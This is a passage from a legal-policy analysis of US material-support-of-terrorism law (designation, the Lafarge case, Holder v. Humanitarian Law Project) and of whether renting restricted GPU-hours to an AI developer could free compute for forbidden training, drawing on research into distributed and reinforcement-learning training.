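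Two groups from the first list, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, challenged their designations in court. In an opinion by Judge Randolph (1999), the court rejected both challenges and expressed no view on whether the Secretary's information was true. Two years later, the court held that a group with property or a presence in the United States is generally entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond before the Secretary designates it.

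The court also declines to review the third finding, that a group threatens US security, because the judges consider this a political question, according to a briefing by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). This finding is supposed to confine the list to threats against the United States, but it is very broad because the statute defines national security to include foreign relations and economic interests. Said, who represented one of Al-Arian's co-defendants, argues that the government in practice treats all political violence by nonstate groups as terrorism and has no standard for when such violence might be justified. He has a point about the standard, although the Secretary can choose to leave a violent group off the list, and courts largely cannot review that choice either.

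### Leaving the list, and contesting it at trial

Designations originally expired after two years unless the Secretary renewed them, but since 2004 they have had no expiration date. A group may petition for removal two years after its designation and two years after each refusal. It must provide evidence that its circumstances have changed enough to justify removal. The Secretary has 180 days to decide, and the group can challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit. If five years pass without such a review, the Secretary must conduct one, but no court can examine the result. The Secretary may also revoke a designation at any time because circumstances have changed or because national security warrants it.

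Removal can be slow. The People's Mojahedin stayed on the list for almost 15 years, until September 2012, and came off only after the D.C. Circuit gave the Secretary four months to rule on its petition.

Revoking a designation does not excuse support given earlier. The United States revoked the al-Nusra Front's designation in July 2025, after the group's successor had overthrown the Syrian government. Someone who sent the group money in 2014 could still in principle be prosecuted, subject to the usual time limits on bringing charges.

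Section 1189 bars a criminal defendant from questioning the validity of a group's designation as a defense at trial. Doyle reports that courts have consistently found this compatible with due process, because the government has to prove that the designation existed, not that it was correct. Courts have also rejected the argument that Congress gave the Secretary too much lawmaking power, in part because the statute requires specific findings. The bar applies only to challenges to the designation, and in *Al-Arian* the trial court held that defendants could still challenge the constitutionality of section 2339B itself.

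Only the listed organization may contest its listing, and it may have no money or lawyer in the United States and little interest in protecting the people who do business with it. A compute provider that lost a large customer to a mistaken listing could not challenge the listing under section 1189, or raise the mistake as a defense if prosecutors charged it.

### Banks and permissions

Section 2339B also imposes a duty that applies only to financial institutions. A bank that learns it holds funds in which a listed group or its agent has an interest must keep the funds and report them to the Treasury, unless the Treasury authorizes otherwise. A bank that knowingly fails to do so owes a civil penalty of $50,000 per violation or twice the amount it should have held, whichever is greater.

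The duty arises only when a bank becomes aware that it holds terrorist money, so this provision does not itself require banks to search for such money, although other laws require them to check their customers. The section imposes no similar duty on cloud firms. The duty would need to be adapted for compute, because a bank can hold funds for years but an unused GPU-hour cannot be stored. The nearest equivalent would be to require the provider to cut off the customer's access, preserve the stored data and logs, and notify the government.

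The Secretary of State, with the Attorney General's agreement, can approve support in advance if it consists of personnel, training or expert advice or assistance. The Secretary may not approve anything that could be used to carry out terrorist activity. This power would not cover a straightforward rental of chips, even to run a hospital's records system. To let compute providers keep harmless services running for a listed customer, Congress would have to write a broader licensing power.

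### Lafarge

The French cement maker Lafarge was the first company the Justice Department prosecuted for material support of terrorism. Its plant in northern Syria, built for about $680 million, opened in 2010, the year before the civil war began. According to the Justice Department's *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support*, Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary paid ISIS and the al-Nusra Front about $5.92 million between August 2013 and October 2014 to keep the plant running.

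The subsidiary made monthly "donations" so that employees, customers and suppliers could get through checkpoints, and it bought raw materials from suppliers that ISIS controlled. It eventually agreed to pay ISIS 750 Syrian pounds for every ton of cement it sold. Middlemen received another $1.11 million. When the company evacuated the plant in September 2014, ISIS took cement worth about $3.21 million.

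The executives wanted to sell cement. In July 2014 one of them wrote that the company was "ready to share the 'cake'", meaning profit. The company expected ISIS, in return for its share, to block cheaper Turkish cement or tax it so that Lafarge's subsidiary could raise its prices. The subsidiary took in about $70.3 million in sales over the period.

They also knew they had something to hide. They had middlemen submit invoices with false descriptions, and many of them used personal email accounts. They backdated the end of one middleman's contract to August 18, 2014, shortly after a United Nations resolution against doing business with the two groups.

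In October 2022 Lafarge and the subsidiary pleaded guilty in Brooklyn to one count of conspiracy under section 2339B. The judge sentenced them to probation, fines of $90.78 million and forfeiture of $687 million. The total, $777.78 million, was about eleven times the subsidiary's sales in the period.

Under section 2339A, the company could have argued that it was paying for safe roads and market share, though prosecutors might still have won, given what was widely known about ISIS by 2014. Under section 2339B, that argument was no defense. The case ended in a plea, however, so no jury tested the evidence. And because the executives falsified records, the case is a poor guide to how the law would treat a firm that openly supplied a designated customer at its usual prices.

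A French court convicted Lafarge separately on April 13, 2026. *Jugement Lafarge* (2026), a critical analysis by the French law firm Gide, reports that the Paris judges put the payments at €5,593,897. They fined the company €1.125 million for financing terrorism and imposed a joint fine of €4.57 million for breaching international sanctions. *An unprecedented verdict* (Kiefer and Lavite, 2026), written for two of the organizations that brought the original complaint, reports that eight individuals were also convicted. Former chief executive Bruno Lafont received six years in prison and, according to JusticeInfo's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), a €225,000 fine.

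According to Gide, the French judges held that the crime of financing terrorism did not depend on whether an attack took place, whether the payer wanted one, or whether the recipient was on any international list. It was enough to pay the money knowing that it was going to terrorist organizations. Gide objects that this reduces the mental element to nothing, which seems overstated, since the judges still required the payer to know who was being paid. The French approach resembles section 2339B but goes further by not requiring that the recipient be listed, which suggests that a recipient-based offense doesn't strictly need a list.

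The judgment is not final. All the defendants appealed on April 28, and Global Cement (2026) reports that a court ordered the release of Lafont and his former deputy, Christian Herrault, on May 27 to await the new trial. Lafarge also remains under investigation in France for alleged complicity in crimes against humanity, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2026).

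### The list since 2025

For most of its history, the list mainly contained groups with political or religious aims. On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to start the process of designating drug cartels, and a month later the State Department listed eight criminal organizations. Six were Mexican cartels, including the Sinaloa and Jalisco New Generation cartels, and the others were the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua and MS-13, which is based in El Salvador. Gangs from Haiti and Ecuador followed, and in November 2025 the department added four far-left groups in Europe. The department listed more than 20 organizations in 2025.

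The statutory definition of terrorist activity can cover what cartels do, even though it excludes using a gun or a bomb for mere personal monetary gain. That exclusion does not apply to assassination or to seizing people to force a third party to act. A company that knows a listed cartel kidnaps people for ransom therefore probably has the knowledge that section 2339B requires, even if nobody there has heard of the listing.

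Ordinary companies are far more likely to deal with a cartel than with ISIS. In parts of Mexico, cartels extort regular payments from farmers, truckers and shopkeepers. If a fruit exporter with American owners pays a weekly fee so that its trucks can use a road, it is doing on a small scale what Lafarge did at ISIS checkpoints. Section 2339B has no exception for payments made under threat. The general defense of duress usually requires an immediate danger of death or serious injury and no reasonable way to avoid it, which is hard to show when a company has paid the fee every week for two years.

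Sales count as material support, as payments do. A dealer who knowingly sells trucks to a listed cartel at full price has provided property, and a landlord who knowingly rents it a warehouse has provided a facility. Both might already have faced charges for laundering money or breaching sanctions, but the listing added a 20-year felony for the same transactions. Banks must now hold and report cartel funds once they become aware of them. The listings also increased the risk of civil suits, because American victims of international terrorism can claim triple damages. However, the *Taamneh* ruling makes such claims hard to win against a supplier of routine services.

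Prosecutors have shown interest in companies too. In May 2025 Galeotti, the Criminal Division head who later reassured developers of neutral digital tools, made corporate support for listed groups, including the cartels, one of his white-collar enforcement priorities. The two positions are compatible because a company violates section 2339B only if it knows whom it is supplying, and a toolmaker may not know who its users are. If an exporter's local manager paid the fee in cash and recorded it as "road maintenance", the dispute would be over what the company knew about the man who collected it.

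## What did Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project decide about support for lawful purposes?

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the plaintiffs wanted to teach armed groups to pursue their aims peacefully, and the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress could make that teaching a crime. The majority reasoned that help with a listed group's lawful work can still further its violence, partly because it frees resources for other uses. That idea, known as fungibility, is the usual justification for punishing support regardless of its purpose.

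### The plaintiffs and what they offered

The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organization in Los Angeles, had taught the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to file human rights complaints at the United Nations and had helped it make peace overtures to the Turkish government. The PKK was formed in 1974 to win a Kurdish state in southeastern Turkey. The Project's president, Ralph Fertig, a retired administrative law judge, joined the suit, as did a Tamil physician and five nonprofit groups that wanted to help the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), or Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state in Sri Lanka.

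Both armed groups did political and humanitarian work and killed many people. A State Department official put the death toll of the PKK's insurgency at more than 22,000. In January 1996 the Tigers set off a truck bomb at the Central Bank in Colombo that killed 100 people and injured more than 1,400. The Secretary of State put both groups on the first list in 1997. The plaintiffs, who had not been charged with a crime, sued the next year.

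Fertig and his organization wanted to train PKK members to use humanitarian and international law to settle disputes, and to teach them to petition bodies such as the United Nations for relief. They also wanted to campaign for the Kurds of Turkey. The Tamil plaintiffs had similar plans, including lessons in claiming tsunami aid and help with peace talks. Sri Lanka's army defeated the Tigers in 2009, while the case was still going on, so the Court considered only political advocacy from the Tamil plaintiffs' plans.

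The plaintiffs originally wanted to give money as well. David Cole, their lawyer, explains in *The First Amendment's Borders*, an article he wrote after losing the case, that the lower courts rejected their claim to a right to donate and that they did not press it before the justices. The majority's remark that money is fungible therefore concerned a kind of support that was no longer in dispute. The decision assumes that the fungibility argument holds for money, its strongest case, and extends it to lessons, where it is much weaker.

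### Knowledge, vagueness and association

The plaintiffs asked the Court to require proof that a defendant intended to further the group's crimes, at least when the support consisted of speech. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, refused. Congress had required the defendant to know a fact about the organization. In section 2339A and a 2002 law on terrorist financing, it had instead referred to how the support would be used, so the difference looked deliberate. Roberts also saw no basis for reading the same words to require intent for speech and only knowledge for everything else. The plaintiffs cited *Scales*, the Communist Party case that the trial judge in *Al-Arian* had relied on. Roberts answered that *Scales* concerned membership, whereas section 2339B punishes giving support.

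Even the dissenters rejected the claim that the statute was too vague. The statute defines "training" as teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge, and the plaintiffs asked whether a geography course would count. Roberts replied that the plaintiffs did not propose to teach geography. He reasoned that an ordinary person would understand that lessons in using international law to settle disputes impart a skill, and that the plaintiffs had called their plans "training" throughout the case.

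The plaintiffs also feared that campaigning for the Kurds would count as a "service" to the PKK. Roberts read that word to cover only work done in coordination with a listed group or at its direction, so the plaintiffs remained free to write, speak and lobby on their own. He did not decide how much contact with the group would turn advocacy into a service, because they had described their plans too generally.

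The freedom of association claim failed because the statute lets people join a listed group and forbids only giving it support. Cole objects that this leaves members with little more than nominal membership, since they may not pay dues or volunteer their time. Robert Chesney, in *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder*, mostly defends the decision but notes that the definition of support includes offering oneself to work under the group's direction. He thinks this comes close to a ban on membership, so *Scales* might require proof of intent after all. The Court did not discuss the issue because the plaintiffs had not proposed to work under a group's direction.

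On the free speech claim, the government argued that the statute regulates conduct and so needed only a moderately strong justification. Roberts disagreed, because the plaintiffs could share general knowledge with the PKK but not teach it a specific skill, so whether their speech was a crime depended on what they said. The government therefore had to meet a more demanding standard. The majority found that it did, reasoning that even peaceful help to groups like the PKK is dangerous.

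### How peaceful help could further violence

Roberts began with fungibility, reasoning that material support is valuable by definition and so frees other resources that the group can put to violent use. The House Judiciary Committee's *Comprehensive Antiterrorism Act of 1995* (1995), a report on a House bill that preceded the 1996 act, states the argument more exactly. In a passage that the dissent quotes, the committee argued that outside funds, goods or services help pay for a group's seemingly legitimate activities and so free "an equal sum" for terrorism.

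A gift frees an equal sum for other uses only if the group would otherwise have paid for the same activity itself. Suppose a group runs a clinic that costs $100,000 a year, and a donor pays $40,000 of the bill. If the group would have found the whole $100,000 without the donor, it now has $40,000 to spend on weapons. If it would have run a smaller clinic for $60,000, the gift has paid for more medical care and freed nothing. Likewise, free lessons in United Nations procedure save the group money only if it would otherwise have hired a teacher. Cole points out that the Court cited no evidence that the PKK was spending anything on human rights advocacy that the plaintiffs' help could have replaced.

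A group may also divert what it receives. Roberts relied on an affidavit in which Kenneth McKune, a State Department official, stated that terrorist groups keep no "firewalls" between their civilian and violent work. According to McKune, some had raised money for charity and spent it on arms, and some used their social and political branches to recruit attackers. The United Nations had closed a Kurdish refugee camp in northern Iraq because the PKK had taken control of it. Roberts thought the PKK could divert skills too. It might negotiate to gain time to recover from setbacks, or use its knowledge of international law to "threaten, manipulate, and disrupt". If it learned to petition for relief, the relief it obtained might include money.

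The third danger was that outside help can give a violent group legitimacy, which makes it easier for the group to survive, recruit and raise funds. Roberts used this point in a footnote to answer the objection that a group cannot turn teaching into weapons. He replied that support for a group's lawful activities helps it to attract money and goods, which it can then use for terrorism.

Roberts also considered foreign relations. Turkey, a NATO ally, was fighting the PKK and would react sharply if Americans helped the group, whatever the help was for. This reason would hold even if the lessons were useless to the PKK.

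The four reasons apply to different kinds of support. A gift frees a group's resources only if it replaces the group's own spending, and the group can divert the gift to violence only if it has a violent use. Legitimacy depends on who the supporter is and whether anyone knows of the help, so it gives little reason to ban an anonymous sale. A ban protects relations with an ally only if the ally objects to the support. Roberts did not have to say whether any one reason would have been enough, because he thought all four applied to the PKK.

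### The evidence and the deference

Roberts said that whether terrorist groups separate their lawful work from their violence is an empirical question, and he answered it largely by relying on the judgments of Congress and the executive branch. The plaintiffs argued that Congress's 1996 finding about "any contribution" concerned only money. Roberts read it more broadly, because the same act banned much more than money and removed the earlier exemption for humanitarian assistance.

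Chief Justice Roberts took the executive's view from an affidavit by McKune, who thought it "highly likely" that any material support would in the end benefit a group's terrorist functions. Peter Margulies (2011), in *Advising Terrorism*, counts ten citations of the affidavit within three pages of the opinion, compared with two citations of independent sources. Margulies had helped to write a brief in support of the statute, so he had no reason to play down the evidence for it.

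That evidence was thin. Cole reports that Congress heard nothing about how contributions affected any particular organization before it made its finding, which covers every foreign group that engages in terrorist activity. There may be hundreds or thousands of them. The lower courts never tested McKune's affidavit because they thought it immaterial, and McKune wrote about funds, financing and goods, not teaching. The House Judiciary Committee had itself written that the ban "only affects one's contribution of financial or material resources", which does not seem to include teaching.

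Roberts wrote that judges must decide for themselves what the First Amendment means, even in national security cases. But he defended the majority's deference to the government's conclusions about foreign threats because judges are badly placed to collect the facts, the facts are hard to obtain, and the statute is meant to prevent attacks before they happen. The government therefore did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before the Court gave weight to its conclusions. Roberts thought it would be dangerous to demand specific proof that the plaintiffs' lessons would lead to attacks.

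Cole calls this "deferential strict scrutiny" and contrasts it with the Court's decision the following term to strike down a ban on violent video games, partly because there was too little evidence that the games made children violent. He also argues that the majority did more than defer. The justices themselves came up with the risks that the PKK might use negotiating lessons to gain time and that its petitions might bring in money, neither of which anyone in the government had suggested. Cole would have sent the case back to the lower courts for fact-finding.

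Roberts can answer the general complaint by pointing out that a government that must wait for proof may have to wait for an attack. His argument about the particular dangers is weaker. His only source for the theory about gaining time was a book on the PKK that described how the group stopped fighting and later resumed. According to Cole, the book gives no sign that the PKK used negotiating skills to do this or that it called the ceasefire in bad faith.

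### Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, accepted that the government has a compelling interest in denying terrorist groups money and other fungible resources, but not that the plaintiffs' help was such a resource. He wrote that teaching the PKK to petition the United Nations is not obviously fungible in the way that "donations of money, food, or computer training" are. He found it far from clear that a group could redirect such teaching to terrorism, or that the teaching would free other resources for it. He gave computer programming as an example of a service that might do either.

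He also thought the majority had misunderstood the petitions. The record showed that the "relief" was recognition under the Geneva Conventions, the treaties on the conduct of war, not money.

Justice Breyer, in dissent, worried that the legitimacy argument had "no natural stopping place." Almost anything said on behalf of a group lends it some legitimacy. If that justified punishing speech, the government could also punish people who praised the group independently, and their praise probably carries more weight than praise the group helped arrange. In the Communist Party cases, the Court had protected people who joined the party for its peaceful aims, even though it accepted Congress's findings that the party belonged to a violent international movement.

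Roberts replied that Congress had banned only support that people coordinate with a listed group or give under its direction. That limit is reasonably clear, but it doesn't follow from the legitimacy argument. Roberts never explained why a group would gain less legitimacy from an admirer who acts alone.

When support consists of speech or association, Breyer would have read the statute to require proof that the defendant intended to help the group's terrorism or knew that the support was significantly likely to help it. Roberts objected that this was the same mental state as in section 2339A, which Congress had chosen not to repeat in section 2339B.

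The justices disagreed much less about ordinary goods and services. Breyer listed money, property, lodging and weapons among the kinds of aid that are inherently more likely to help terrorism, either directly or because they are fungible. He wrote that proof that the defendant gave such aid would normally be enough to convict if the government also proved the statute's other requirements. Margulies concludes that all nine justices agreed that Congress could ban cash donations. That is a fair reading, though Breyer did not have to rule on such donations.

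### Whether the argument can be narrowed

Cole warns that the decision criminalizes people whom hardly anyone would call supporters of terrorism. In 2009 the Carter Center, former President Jimmy Carter's organization, monitored an election in Lebanon and explained to Hezbollah, a listed group with candidates in the race, what the Center's monitors would look for. Cole thinks this was "expert advice" and therefore a felony. Chesney replies that few if any of the prosecutions since 2001 had involved anything like what the plaintiffs proposed. He admits that this is only partly reassuring, because the prospect of prosecution can deter people from lawful and useful work.

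Margulies defends the result by arguing that a terrorist group knows its own plans and outsiders don't, so it resembles a company that hides its losses from investors. When a respected negotiator arranges a truce for the group, the other side relies partly on the negotiator's reputation, and the group can use the pause to rearm. The negotiator's good intentions do not prevent this and may even make the deception more convincing. Margulies compares section 2339B to the rules that restrict what lawyers in a pending trial may tell the press but leave other lawyers free to comment. Likewise, anyone not working with a listed group may say what they like about it.

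He concedes a good deal to the critics. He thinks there was ample independent research on how terrorist groups break their agreements, which the majority should have cited instead of relying on the government's affidavit. He thinks that by "legitimacy" Roberts meant a practical advantage in recruiting and raising funds, but that the word could be read more broadly, to let Congress silence anyone who made a group look good. He also finds it unclear why teaching international law imparts a "specific skill" when anyone can look the subject up online.

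Margulies's theory fits negotiators better than teachers, because a negotiator lends his reputation to a particular deal, while someone who teaches United Nations procedure vouches for nothing. His comparison with bad accounting is also too general. One researcher he cites reports that Hamas has a reputation for financial transparency because it wants to attract charitable donations, though she concedes that some of its operations may involve money laundering and smuggling. The protection he sees for independent voices may also be smaller than he hopes. He would extend it to mediators and to lawyers who challenge a group's listing, but the majority decided neither point, and the government had told the justices that a lawyer hired by a listed group would break the law by filing an amicus brief for it in the Supreme Court.

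Chesney reads the decision as applying the fungibility argument to money and "monetizable assets", and the legitimacy argument to the ban on training. He thinks the majority was right about the few activities in front of it and decided little about harder cases.

Roberts wrote in the opinion that material support in general frees resources. He did not limit this to things a group could sell, so a prosecutor could quote him about almost any useful service. Chesney's version is easier to defend because it covers only support that a group can turn into something else. But when the group uses a gift as the donor intended, his version still has to assume that the gift replaced money the group would otherwise have spent.

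### What the Court left open, and what courts have done since

Roberts closed by listing questions the majority had not decided. Some future uses of the statute against speech might still violate the First Amendment, and a ban on independent speech might be unconstitutional even if the government proved that the speech helped terrorists. The majority also left open whether Congress could apply the same prohibition to support for domestic organizations, a question that would matter to any law whose list included American companies.

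He had also noted in section 2339B's favor that it applies to a limited number of groups, which can seek judicial review, and that Congress had narrowed its terms over the years and allowed some exceptions. Most important to him, Congress had not restricted independent advocacy.

Cole argues that courts should apply the decision only to speech coordinated with a foreign group, and only when the government restricts that speech for national security reasons. He gives a practical reason for treating domestic groups differently. The government can inspect their accounts, freeze their assets and prosecute them directly, so it has less need to cut off their supporters.

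The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took a similar view in a 2011 case in which Cole was again a lawyer for the plaintiffs. The government had designated the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon, a charity with alleged ties to a Saudi organization, as a supporter of terrorism under a separate sanctions program and had frozen all its assets. A local community group wanted to join the charity in holding demonstrations and a press conference against the designation. The government argued that it should win under *Humanitarian Law Project*. The judges disagreed, partly because the charity was at least in some respects a domestic organization. They also saw little risk that the community group's help would free money for terrorism, since the charity's assets were frozen.

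That reasoning makes fungibility depend on the recipient's circumstances. Lower courts had been less careful in earlier cases about money, some of which Margulies collects. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit refused to require proof that financial assistance could be traced to a particular terrorist act, since money is fungible and terrorists can't be expected to keep good accounts. In 2005 the Ninth Circuit compared donating money to donating bombs. In 2008 the Seventh Circuit found that even genuine welfare spending by Hamas reinforced its violence, because some of the money supported the families of dead and captured fighters. That argument doesn't depend on fungibility, since the charitable work itself makes it easier to recruit attackers.

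The later *Taamneh* ruling is compatible with *Humanitarian Law Project* because it concerns civil liability for a particular attack, not what Congress may forbid. A supplier can therefore be guilty of supporting a listed group without being legally responsible for what the group does.

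## Do GPU-hours free up resources in the way that money does?

GPU-hours can free resources for forbidden work, but only if the developer controls other chips, and only up to the amount of permitted work it would have run on them. A similar ceiling applies to money, but freed money can pay for anything, whereas freed chips may not suit the forbidden work. Suppose the data center operator in the earlier example rents its 1,000 chips to the developer for a month, under a contract that allows only the chatbot. The rental could still help with an unauthorized training run in three ways:

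- Diversion: the developer breaks the contract and trains on the rented chips.
- Displacement: the developer keeps the contract, but moves the chatbot off its own chips and trains on those.
- Savings: the rental leaves the developer with money that it would otherwise have spent on the chatbot, and it buys compute elsewhere.

Diversion, the obvious danger, has little to do with fungibility, because the customer has lied about how it will use the compute. A conduct-based offense already covers a provider that knows about the lie. To justify punishing a provider whose customer tells the truth, Congress would have to rely on displacement or savings.

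### Savings and the market price

A provider that charges the market price saves its customer little or nothing. The fungibility argument developed around gifts. A donor who pays a clinic's bills may free up money for the group that runs it, but a landlord who charges the clinic full rent does not. If the developer pays the $1.44 million assumed earlier for the month, it has that much less to spend on anything else.

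Free or discounted compute is different because it can save the developer money. If the operator charged nothing for the month, and the developer would otherwise have paid for it, the developer would keep $1.44 million. It could then try to buy 720,000 unrestricted GPU-hours from another supplier.

Whether the customer could use the money it saved to buy more compute depends on the market. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that the best-funded developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there are many other possible sellers. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, the saved money may not buy any more compute. A shortage also makes a sale at the normal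 price more helpful than the price alone would indicate, because the customer might not have found the chips elsewhere. It would then have had to run the chatbot on its own chips, so the sale helps by freeing those chips for other work.

### How much displacement is possible

Let B be the number of GPU-hours of permitted work that the developer would have run on its own chips without the rental. Let G be the number of restricted GPU-hours it receives, and s the share of the freed chips that suit the forbidden job. Then:

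freed GPU-hours ≤ s × min(B, G)

Here, min(B, G) is the smaller of B and G. The rental cannot free more hours than it supplies, and it frees none by running work that the developer would never have done on its own chips.

Courts have made the same calculation for money. Said quotes an example from the Seventh Circuit's 2008 decision on Hamas. If Hamas budgets $2 million for terrorism and $2 million for social services, and then receives $100,000 for social services, it can move $100,000 of its own money from social services to terrorism. Here B is $2 million, G is $100,000, and s is 100 percent because any dollar can replace any other.

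For compute the answer varies much more. The table assumes a 30-day month and an s of 80 percent.

| Developer's position without the rental | B | G | Most it can free for forbidden work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 3,000 chips and runs the chatbot on 1,500 | 1,080,000 | 720,000 | 576,000 |
| Owns 3,000 chips and runs the chatbot on 400 | 288,000 | 720,000 | 230,400 |
| Owns 3,000 chips but would have had no chatbot | 0 | 720,000 | 0 |
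| Owns no chips | 0 | 720,000 | 0 |

With 576,000 freed GPU-hours, the developer could use 800 chips for forbidden training for the whole month. At the 400 trillion operations per second assumed earlier, the chips would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the 10^26 threshold in the same example. But a developer that starts a chatbot only because it could rent the chips frees no GPU-hours, just as a gift that pays for an additional clinic frees no money for weapons.

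The developer with no chips of its own also frees nothing, unless it already leases some from a firm that doesn't restrict their use. It can move the chatbot off 1,000 such chips as easily as off chips it had bought, so B should count work on any chips that the developer can freely reassign.

The limit also applies to all restricted rentals together. Suppose three operators each rent 1,000 chips to the developer that was running its chatbot on 1,500 chips. Before allowing for suitability, the first rental can free 720,000 GPU-hours and the second another 360,000, but the third frees nothing because the developer has no more permitted work to move. This limit differs from the usual assumption about terrorist finance that every additional dollar does some harm. The limit is also awkward for a criminal statute because an operator would rarely know how much the others were supplying.

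B and G need to be in comparable hours. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compares three chips that companies use for AI work. The fastest does arithmetic about ten times as fast as the slowest, but moves data to and from its memory only about four times as fast. An hour on the fastest chip might therefore replace ten hours on the slowest for one job and four for another.

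Anthropic's spending suggests how large B can be at a big developer. Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts the company's 2025 computing costs at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for running models for customers. If a developer with that split could move all its customer workloads to restricted chips and use every freed chip for research and training, its capacity for that work would grow by about two-thirds. That would be substantial help, even though the restricted chips would be serving genuine customers.

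Such a developer might not need the help, however. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that most R&D compute spending goes to other work, such as experiments. A developer determined to do one forbidden run could postpone some of its experiments and use those chips. The restricted rental would then let it avoid delaying those experiments, but would not be what made the run possible.

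### Why freed chips may be of little use

Unlike money, GPU-hours expire. A group that saves $1,000 a week can buy a truck at the end of the year, but a developer that frees 20 chips every night cannot save those hours to run 1,000 chips in December. It can use the freed chips for forbidden work only if that work is ready to run when they become available.

Uneven customer traffic makes it harder for a developer to free up its own chips by renting others. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a day of requests to Microsoft's language-model service and found that the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average traffic. If a developer rents chips only to handle such peaks, it frees its own chips only then, perhaps for an hour or two each evening.

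Large training runs also need chips that can communicate quickly. In ordinary training, many chips work on different batches of data and combine their corrections to the model before any chip takes the next step. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that chips in one machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second and machines in one data center exchange tens of gigabytes per second, while a home internet connection carries hundreds of megabits per second at best. For a model with a billion or more parameters (its adjustable numbers), one exchange over a residential line can take tens of minutes, while a step in a data center takes less than a second. One failed chip can also stop the whole run. Meta used 16,384 chips to train its largest Llama 3 model and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

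Chips that a developer frees from customer service may be in small groups in several cities. Each chip also needs enough memory to hold its part of the model. The chips that Li and colleagues compare have between 32 and 80 gigabytes, so a model divided to fit the 80-gigabyte chips would have to be divided differently to fit the 32-gigabyte ones.

Even chips in the same building may not be usable together. *Spotlight* (2026) examined the training of an image generator with the help of cheap rented chips that the cloud firm could take back at short notice. More than half the time, over 20 percent of the available chips could not be used for work that had to be shared among several chips in one machine, because the other chips in their machine were missing.

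A lease can also forbid the developer to resell access, so that it cannot legally turn unused chatbot hours into cash. The developer could still run another company's permitted work on the restricted chips in exchange for the use of that company's unrestricted chips. This would be displacement through a partner, and a lease that bars resale but not work for third parties might allow it.

These limits all reduce s or the number of hours the developer can use, and for a large conventional training run they may reduce one or the other to almost nothing. Recent engineering has weakened several of these limits.

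### Training across distant sites

Google DeepMind has developed a way to train one model in several places with much less communication between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Each site trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges pieces of it with a central program, without waiting for the slowest site. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while ordinary training needed 198. Average scores on standard tests were 64.1 percent with this method and 64.4 percent with ordinary training.

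The experiments most relevant to fungibility involve chips that are available only part of the time. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated a day-night cycle in which extra chips came and went. When the extra chips periodically doubled the number of groups at work, training took 25 percent less time for the same total computation. With conventional training, the same extra chips saved no time. The team also mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run without making the model worse. A developer with this method could use many of the scattered evening hours that conventional training would waste.

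These were small models, though. The largest in the paper had 9 billion parameters and was trained on 141 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 8 × 10^21 operations, or about 1/13,000 of the 10^26 threshold in the example. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), which considers what such methods mean for AI governance, reports earlier evidence that the methods work better as models grow. Nobody in these sources has shown that the methods work at the scale a ban on advanced models would presumably target.

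Other groups have gone further and used volunteers' computers. Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer chips and internet connections. They dealt with the memory problem by dividing the model into seven stages, so that no machine had to hold more than one, and they compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, the system was 63 percent as efficient as a centralized one. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model, trained over ordinary internet links, that performs broadly as well as centrally trained models of similar size.

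Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the largest completed decentralized training projects had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models of the time. The compute used by these projects was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. The gap would close in five and a half years if both rates continued, but Epoch AI doubts that these projects can gather enough chips this decade. Spreading training across more sites also makes it less efficient. Going from one site to eight is equivalent to reducing training compute by a factor of 1.5, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six.

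A developer that frees chips by renting others is better placed than a volunteer network to use them in a large training run, because it probably owns a few large sites with good network connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a very large run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites first. For such a developer, distance alone is no longer a good reason to assume that freed chips are useless.

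### Training that looks like customer service

Reinforcement learning weakens the limits even more. In this training, a model makes many attempts at tasks, called "rollouts". A program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favor what worked. Producing rollouts means running the model, as a chatbot operator does, and the chips that produce different rollouts hardly need to communicate with each other.

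Rollouts take up much of training. In tests by Gao and colleagues, they accounted for over 70 percent of training time. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a model that operates computers, describes a setup with 512 chips, half of which only produced rollouts. In INTELLECT-2, a volunteer project, the machines producing rollouts used four times as much compute as those adjusting the model, according to Epoch AI.

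Gao and colleagues built a system that produces rollouts on chips already serving customers, using whatever capacity the customers' requests leave free. The training chips and the customer-serving chips can be in different data centers because each round of training leaves more than 95 percent of the model's parameters unchanged, so the system sends only the changes. In their tests, sending them took less than 20 seconds over a 20-gigabit link. Training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as it did with a fixed set of chips, and customers still got their answers within the promised time. The tests were modest, with at most 64 customer-serving chips.

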